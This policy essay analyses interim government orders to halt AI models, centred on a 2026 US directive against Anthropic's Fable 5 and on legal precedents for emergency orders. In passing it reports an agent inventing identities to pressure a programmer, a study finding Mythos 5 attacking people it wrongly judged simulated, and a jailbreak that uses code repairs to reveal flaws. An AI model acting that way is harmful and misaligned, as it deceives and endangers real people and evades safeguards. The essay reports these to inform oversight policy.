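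On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He did not list all of them, so it was unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's December results on two OpenAI models show that it continued at least some of its work. But a tester with no legal right to a model can lose access again without anyone issuing an order.

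### Stopping the model and continuing the test

An order can stop people from using a model while letting evaluators continue to test it. The June directive didn't make this distinction and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have cut off testers as well as customers. A better order would specify who may continue testing, on which machines and with what connections. It would also reduce the one-off loss from disruption in the formula for stopping, which makes an early stop easier to justify.

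Testing in isolation is safer, but it can miss some of the behaviour that prompted the order. In July an agent invented identities and used them to pressure a real programmer, which it could not have done on a sealed network. AISI later recreated the situation in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of a fault even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour in the same simulation is harder to interpret, because the model might still behave badly elsewhere.

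Testers who want to continue after an intervention need the same model, so the developer should freeze a copy of it, along with its instructions, tools and filters, before making any change. Testers can then finish the original tests and find out later what the intervention changed. But the developer must protect one more set of weights from theft, and the results will become less relevant as the company moves on to newer versions. It is also impossible to freeze the outside websites and services that an agent used.

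The test environment needs a record too. The SC Media opinion piece *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" showing which version and configuration ran. Its example is Irregular, a testing company that traced incidents disclosed by several customers to one fault in one test scenario. With good receipts, the company could tell each customer which of their runs the fault had affected. An overseer could then discard those runs and keep the rest instead of restarting the whole evaluation.

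Limiting who sees interim results, as data monitoring committees do in medicine, can reduce the pressure on testers and developers. The British government similarly limits what it says in public. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, Narayan (2026) declined to give "a running commentary on models being tested". A developer can then share an early result without having to explain it to journalists right away. But secrecy can hide a warning from someone who could have acted on it, as happened at OpenAI between May and July. Any sign that a model is escaping or causing lasting harm should therefore be exempt and go immediately to whoever can stop the run.

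A government can also separate the team that tests from the body that decides. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the original plans for the institute, gave it the job of building up evidence to inform policy. A developer may speak more freely to such a team, but only if it believes the team will not pass on everything it hears. The two bodies could agree in advance which findings the testers must report, such as a confirmed escape or a completed attack, and let the testers check preliminary doubts before sharing them. The decision-makers would then sometimes learn of a real danger a few days late. They would also have to judge evidence they had not gathered, so at least one tester should be available to explain it.

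Stopping an evaluation early, however carefully, usually leaves some planned work undone. The testers should publish a list of the unfinished work and the reason each item was not completed, so that nobody later mistakes a missing result for a reassuring one. In the example of the model that tried to send out passwords, they might record that they completed 40 of 60 planned runs with outside connections available, and none with the newest version of the model. Some entries may have to stay confidential, because a detailed list could show an attacker where to look for weaknesses. The list also cannot include tests that nobody had thought of.

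## What makes an interim order legitimate

To make a legitimate interim order, an authority must have the legal power to make it and must use that power fairly enough that a developer who disagrees still has reason to comply. An order that fails either condition is a bad one, even if the authority is right about the danger. Fair procedure matters more than usual for interim orders because there is not yet a final determination to prove the order right.

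### The directive against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a more restricted related model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department used export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of those powers for such a purpose. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

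The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, names Amazon as the company that had warned the officials. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also builds its own models.

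Fable 5 would refuse a request to attack a server, but it would repair flaws in code if asked. An attacker could study the repairs to work out the original flaws, then exploit them wherever the old code was still running.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Before the launch, testers including the US government and AISI had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. Anthropic said that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could release almost no new models.

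The argument about consistency is good. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker, because it covers only the flaws shown in the demonstration. The same trick is more dangerous on a model that is better at finding flaws, so officials needed to know whether the trick could bring out abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. The government has published nothing that shows whether anyone tested that.

Access came back in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Officials had reportedly required Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before the model could return. Mowshowitz thought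 that was impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to recognise it. In the end Anthropic trained a filter against the known technique, and the government evidently accepted it.

The government never published its technical evidence, the standard it applied or its reasons for lifting the order, so outsiders can't tell whether there was a serious danger, whether the filter removed it, or whether the two sides simply compromised. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

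The order's lack of stated reasons also encouraged suspicion about motives, because outsiders could not easily tell whether it was issued for security or revenge. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that relations had broken down earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) presents the June order as punishment of a disfavoured company, and links to Reason's own report of a judge's ruling in August that the administration's clampdown on Anthropic violated the First Amendment. None of this proves that the directive was retaliation, and Amazon's warning is enough to explain it.

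### The delay of GPT-5.6

The same month, the government took a gentler approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, making a request that delayed its release until July. The White House had used its influence in this way before. In May, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #167* that the White House had vetoed a plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, and he doubted that it had the legal power to do so.

A request before release has advantages. Nobody loses a service they already rely on, the officials and the company can settle the details quickly, and neither has to reveal the problem to attackers. But a company can rarely challenge a request in court, because it has no order to take to a judge and often no written reasons.

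American courts sometimes treat a government "request" as coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about them. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship and held it unconstitutional. OpenAI would have needed to show comparable pressure. The directive against Anthropic was a warning by example, not a direct threat to OpenAI. A company that needs officials' goodwill also has reasons not to sue them. Officials could at least put each request in writing, state that compliance is voluntary, and publish the request once the danger has passed.

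### The case for speed and secrecy

The government's side of the June dispute deserves more attention than it usually gets. Three days after a powerful model's release, officials had learned that a simple instruction could get past its safeguards. If they were right about the danger, waiting until Monday would have given attackers the weekend to use the technique, and a public hearing then would have taught it to anyone who didn't already know it. According to Mowshowitz, the officials called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and complained afterwards that he had explained why no shutdown was necessary instead of ordering one. They may also have had intelligence that they could not safely share, perhaps about a foreign group already using the technique.

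Amodei had also asked for speed. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that same week, compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for stronger powers two days before the directive arrived.

These arguments justify keeping the jailbreak secret until Anthropic had blocked it, but not withholding which law the order rested on, how long it would last or what would end it. Knowing that an order expires in fourteen days, for example, doesn't help an attacker.

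*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. How far the Constitution protects a model or its output as speech remains unsettled. Whatever the answer, a company that can lose its main product overnight, without explanation, may become reluctant to criticise the officials who can take it away.

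### Three legal tests applied to June

Courts have long experience of ordering people to stop before anyone has settled the facts. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) sets out the current American test. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in dispute. A party that wants a preliminary injunction, it held, must show four things:

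- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardship favours it;
- the order is in the public interest.

If Anthropic had asked a judge to suspend the directive, it could have shown irreparable harm fairly easily, since customers were leaving and companies can seldom recover such losses from the government. Its chance of winning is impossible to estimate without knowing the directive's legal basis. If Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Anthropic would have faced a serious obstacle. That law exempts export decisions from the statute under which courts ordinarily review agencies, so Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. On hardship and the public interest, judges tend to defer to officials who invoke national security, as the Supreme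 Court deferred to naval officers in *Winter*. So Anthropic might well have lost without anyone establishing that Fable 5 was dangerous.

The result could easily be different if the government had to ask the judge for the order. Under *Winter*, it would then have to prove that serious harm was likely, not just possible. A verbal account of one narrow jailbreak might not have met that standard. A law on interim orders therefore has to specify who must go to court, because that may decide more cases than the wording of the test.

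The English test is easier to meet for the party that wants a stop. Under Lord Diplock's approach in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), a patent dispute over surgical stitches, the applicant needs to show only that there is a serious question to be tried. The court then asks whether money could later compensate whichever side its interim decision turns out to have wronged. If not, it considers which course risks the greater injustice (the "balance of convenience"). If the two sides are evenly matched, it will usually leave things as they are.

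A British judge faced with the June facts would probably have found a serious question to be tried, but only after seeing some evidence. Compensation could have covered part of Anthropic's losses, but it could not undo a successful cyberattack on a hospital. English courts normally require a private applicant to promise such compensation in case the order proves unjustified, though they often excuse public authorities. The balance of convenience would have depended on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, and the record contains too little evidence on that question. Trying to preserve the status quo would not have helped the judge decide much either, because the model had been on sale for three days and each side could claim that its preferred position was the normal one.

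In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government should have held an oral hearing before ending George Eldridge's disability benefits. The Court weighed three things: the importance of what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden the safeguard would place on the government. Eldridge lost, partly because he could have a full hearing later and recover the money if he won.

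Anthropic and its customers stood to lose a lot in June, since the company says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. The risk of a mistake also looks considerable if officials relied on a single demonstration. An obvious extra safeguard would have been for technical staff on both sides to try the same technique on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and compare the results, which might have taken an afternoon. But the officials feared what attackers might do in the meantime. Nobody outside knows exactly what the two sides said in the call to Amodei, or whether government testers had already made the comparison, so it is hard to say how much the safeguard would have helped.

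### A hearing before or after the order

A hypothetical example shows why the exact timing of a hearing matters less than holding one soon. Suppose an authority is considering an 18-day order, the same length as the June directive, and each needless day does 1 unit of harm. Suppose also that half of such orders are mistaken, and that a day's discussion with the developer would expose half of the mistakes and never wrongly clear a dangerous model.

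| Procedure | Expected loss from mistaken orders | Added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Order without discussion | 9 units | None |
| Discuss for a day, then order | 4.5 units | One more day of a possibly dangerous model |
| Order at once, discuss the next day | 4.75 units | None |

Issuing the order first and discussing it the next day leads to a loss only a quarter of a unit larger than discussing it first. Since the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous, the extra loss is worth accepting if a dangerous model would do more than half a unit of lasting harm per day. If an abrupt stop also causes the one-off loss of 20 units used earlier, the daily harm would have to exceed 10.5 units to justify ordering first. In both cases, issuing the order without any discussion leads to a far larger loss than issuing it at once and discussing it the next day.

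American mining law follows this pattern. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger to the public at a surface mine must stop the work immediately. The operator can then ask for temporary relief, and the government must answer within five days. The order lapses after 30 days unless officials have held a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement, even though the operator gets no hearing before work stops.

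### How the drilling moratorium failed in court

Even a real emergency does not excuse an order that goes much further than the evidence supports. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill. The Interior Department responded with a six-month moratorium on drilling in more than 500 feet of water, which halted work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued.

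On 22 June 2010, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the deepwater drilling moratorium in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. He accepted that the government could react to a disaster, but found that it had not explained how one rig's failure showed that all the others were dangerous, or justified the 500-foot threshold when much of its supporting report concerned deeper wells. The report's summary also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, and several of them publicly objected that they had not.

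An appeal court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling. On 12 July the department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with a fuller explanation. The new one was based on a rig's equipment instead of the depth of the water, but it stopped nearly the same rigs. The department lifted it in October, some weeks early. Feldman held the department in contempt for evading his order, but the appeal court overturned that finding in 2012 because his order had blocked the first moratorium without prohibiting a better-reasoned replacement.

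Hornbeck's victory therefore did little to restart drilling, but it made the government produce a proper justification within three weeks. That is a good result if the danger is real, since the public keeps its protection and learns the reason for it, but it also gives officials whose order is a pretext a second chance to justify it more convincingly.

The June directive fitted its purpose even less well. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5. It barred foreigners but, as written, did not stop American criminals from using the technique. Export law explains the wording, since it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States. But a legal category suited to blueprints for missile parts is a poor match for a flaw that anyone can exploit. Under the kind of review that Feldman applied, the government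 would have had to explain the mismatch, though the exemption for export decisions might have spared it from doing so.

### The parts of a fair procedure

These cases suggest seven elements that a law on interim orders should contain. An authority can supply some of them after issuing the order if there is no time beforehand.

| Element | When an emergency order needs it | What happened in June 2026 |
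|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Before the order | Export controls, in a new use |
| Stated reasons | A short statement at once, a full one within days | National security, without details |
| A chance to answer | A call first if possible, a hearing within days | A call to Amodei, then meetings from 15 June |
| Narrow scope | In the order itself | Foreigners on paper, everyone in practice |
| An expiry date | In the order itself | None made public |
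| Independent review | Within about a week | None known |
| A way to handle secret evidence | In time for the review | Unknown |

An oversight body must have legal authority before it issues an interim order, because a later hearing cannot create that authority. The order should also state its scope and expiry date from the start, since writing them down takes minutes and an official who cannot specify the scope has not finished deciding what to stop.

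If an interim order has an expiry date, the authority must renew it to keep the stop in place, and the developer doesn't have to act to end it. When an American federal judge restrains someone without notice, the order normally lapses after 14 days, and the judge may extend it once, for good cause, for a similar period. Under that rule, the June directive would have needed a renewal, with reasons, to stay in force for its last four days. The EU's emergency power over AI models has no maximum length, so it has the same weakness. A fixed expiry could end the stop on a dangerous model because an agency was slow, so the law should allow an extension if the agency shows a reviewer what it still needs to find out.

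A reviewer can work quickly, even with secret evidence. On 15 June 1971 a judge temporarily stopped the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The courts examined part of the government's evidence in closed session, and the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on 30 June. The dispute was three days shorter than the suspension of Fable 5. The three dissenting justices objected strongly to the haste, and a technical dispute about a model might need more time than one about documents, but a judge assisted by an independent expert could probably decide within a week whether a stop should continue for another two weeks.

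The reviewer's own interests also need checking. Critics of the *Hornbeck* ruling pointed out that Judge Feldman had owned shares in oil and drilling companies. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one, so an expert panel would face the same objection more often than a court does.

Secret evidence makes it harder for a developer to answer the case against it, but the developer can usually answer part of that case. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeal court held in 2014 that the government should first have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. Britain goes further in some national security cases by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and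 argue for the affected party but generally can't discuss the material with that party. An advocate in an AI case would need a technical adviser with the same clearance, because the important question might be whether a demonstration on one model also works on another.

### The independence of the testing centre

A reviewer depends on evidence, and in the United States the obvious source is CAISI, the government's own testing centre. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the June directive, so a finding that the jailbreak was trivial would have contradicted its own Secretary. The centre is in a weak position to do that because it has no permanent head and no publications of its own, though in late 2024, under an earlier name, it did publish joint reports with AISI on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

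American aviation had a similar problem when the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, began in 1967 with ties to the same department as the Federal Aviation Administration, whose mistakes it sometimes had to expose. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. It still cannot ground an aircraft, but it publishes its recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each in writing within 90 days. A testing centre set up this way would publish its finding on a disputed AI model, with the dangerous details removed, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to explain any order that departed from it. For an interim order, the Secretary would have to reply within days.

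Congress may find it harder to protect the centre's head from dismissal. *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent, allowed such protection at some independent agencies, but Mowshowitz was already treating it as finished in the week that Fable 5 returned. A duty to publish may therefore be a more durable safeguard than job protection. The centre could also report every six months how many stops and delays the government ordered or requested, how long each lasted, and whether later tests confirmed the danger. The reports would have to include informal requests, like the one about GPT-5.6, or officials would use those instead of formal orders.

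Companies hold back evidence too. In November the evaluators at METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. As Reason points out, METR said Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Some of that evidence may have been properly confidential. But a developer that demands reasons from the government has a weaker case if outsiders cannot see the evidence for its own safety claims.

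### Rules written by the largest companies

The developers most likely to face an order are also helping to write the rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reproduces an Axios report, quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calling Amodei's plans "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits but small companies cannot. If compliance cost $10 million per model, it would take 0.1% of the income of a company earning $10 billion a year, and half the income of one earning $20 million.

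Congress could meet most of this objection by applying the rules only to frontier models, which small companies rarely train. Axios notes the opposite worry, that smaller models are also dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Interim orders differ in that they impose no burden until a warning appears, but a mistaken stop that would barely affect a large company could put a small one out of business. Quick review therefore matters more to small companies.

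In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) focuses more on who proposes the rules than on their content. He agrees that competition is pushing developers towards dangerous choices, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Amodei may be sincere, but his company would still benefit if a slowdown preserved its lead. This is a stronger argument against letting the industry regulate itself than against a law that could halt Anthropic's models along with everyone else's.

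A company can also use an interim order against a rival by reporting a weakness in the rival's model to the government. In June, Amazon had mixed interests because it competed with Anthropic but would lose money if Anthropic failed. An authority should welcome such a report, ask what interest the informant has, and try the reported technique on comparable models from other developers, including the informant's. If several models fail in the same way, an order against only one of them needs a special reason.

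### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, alongside the delay to Anthropic's own training, Amodei published what he calls an early outline of federal legislation. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could then block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a further principle under which regulators could stop models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

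This would supply the legal authority that was doubtful in June and extend it to stages inside a company that almost no American legal power now covers. Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, which seems to be a response to the Fable 5 directive. Congress would still have to write that process, including the deadlines and the expiry date.

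Reason objects that he leaves "unacceptable risk" undefined, and that he proposes to give more power to a government that has already treated his company arbitrarily. The second objection is less persuasive. The government stopped Fable 5 without any such law, so rejecting one would let officials keep the power they improvised and leave developers without a procedure. The missing definition is a more serious fault, because a hostile administration could follow a fair process and still reach a political decision if the standard was vague enough. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the government to show that a model adds substantially to the danger from models already available. That requirement would have made the comparison with GPT-5.5 central to the June dispute.

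Amodei would also let states adopt stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. Liability would give a developer a reason to act on a warning before anyone ordered it to. But if several states could order stops, a developer might receive conflicting orders about the same model, so the law would need to specify whose order applies until the dispute is resolved.

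OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds comes from an essay Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also treats competition as a protection against the concentration of power. It does not propose that a government should be able to stop a developer that passes a threshold without proving its safeguards. The two plans could fit together, because shared thresholds would give a regulator a more definite standard than "unacceptable risk", and Amodei's process would help enforce them.

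Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that they have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban passed by elected legislators would have a stronger democratic basis than a decision by one department, but officials would still have to judge, perhaps from an unfinished evaluation, whether a particular model was powerful enough to be banned.
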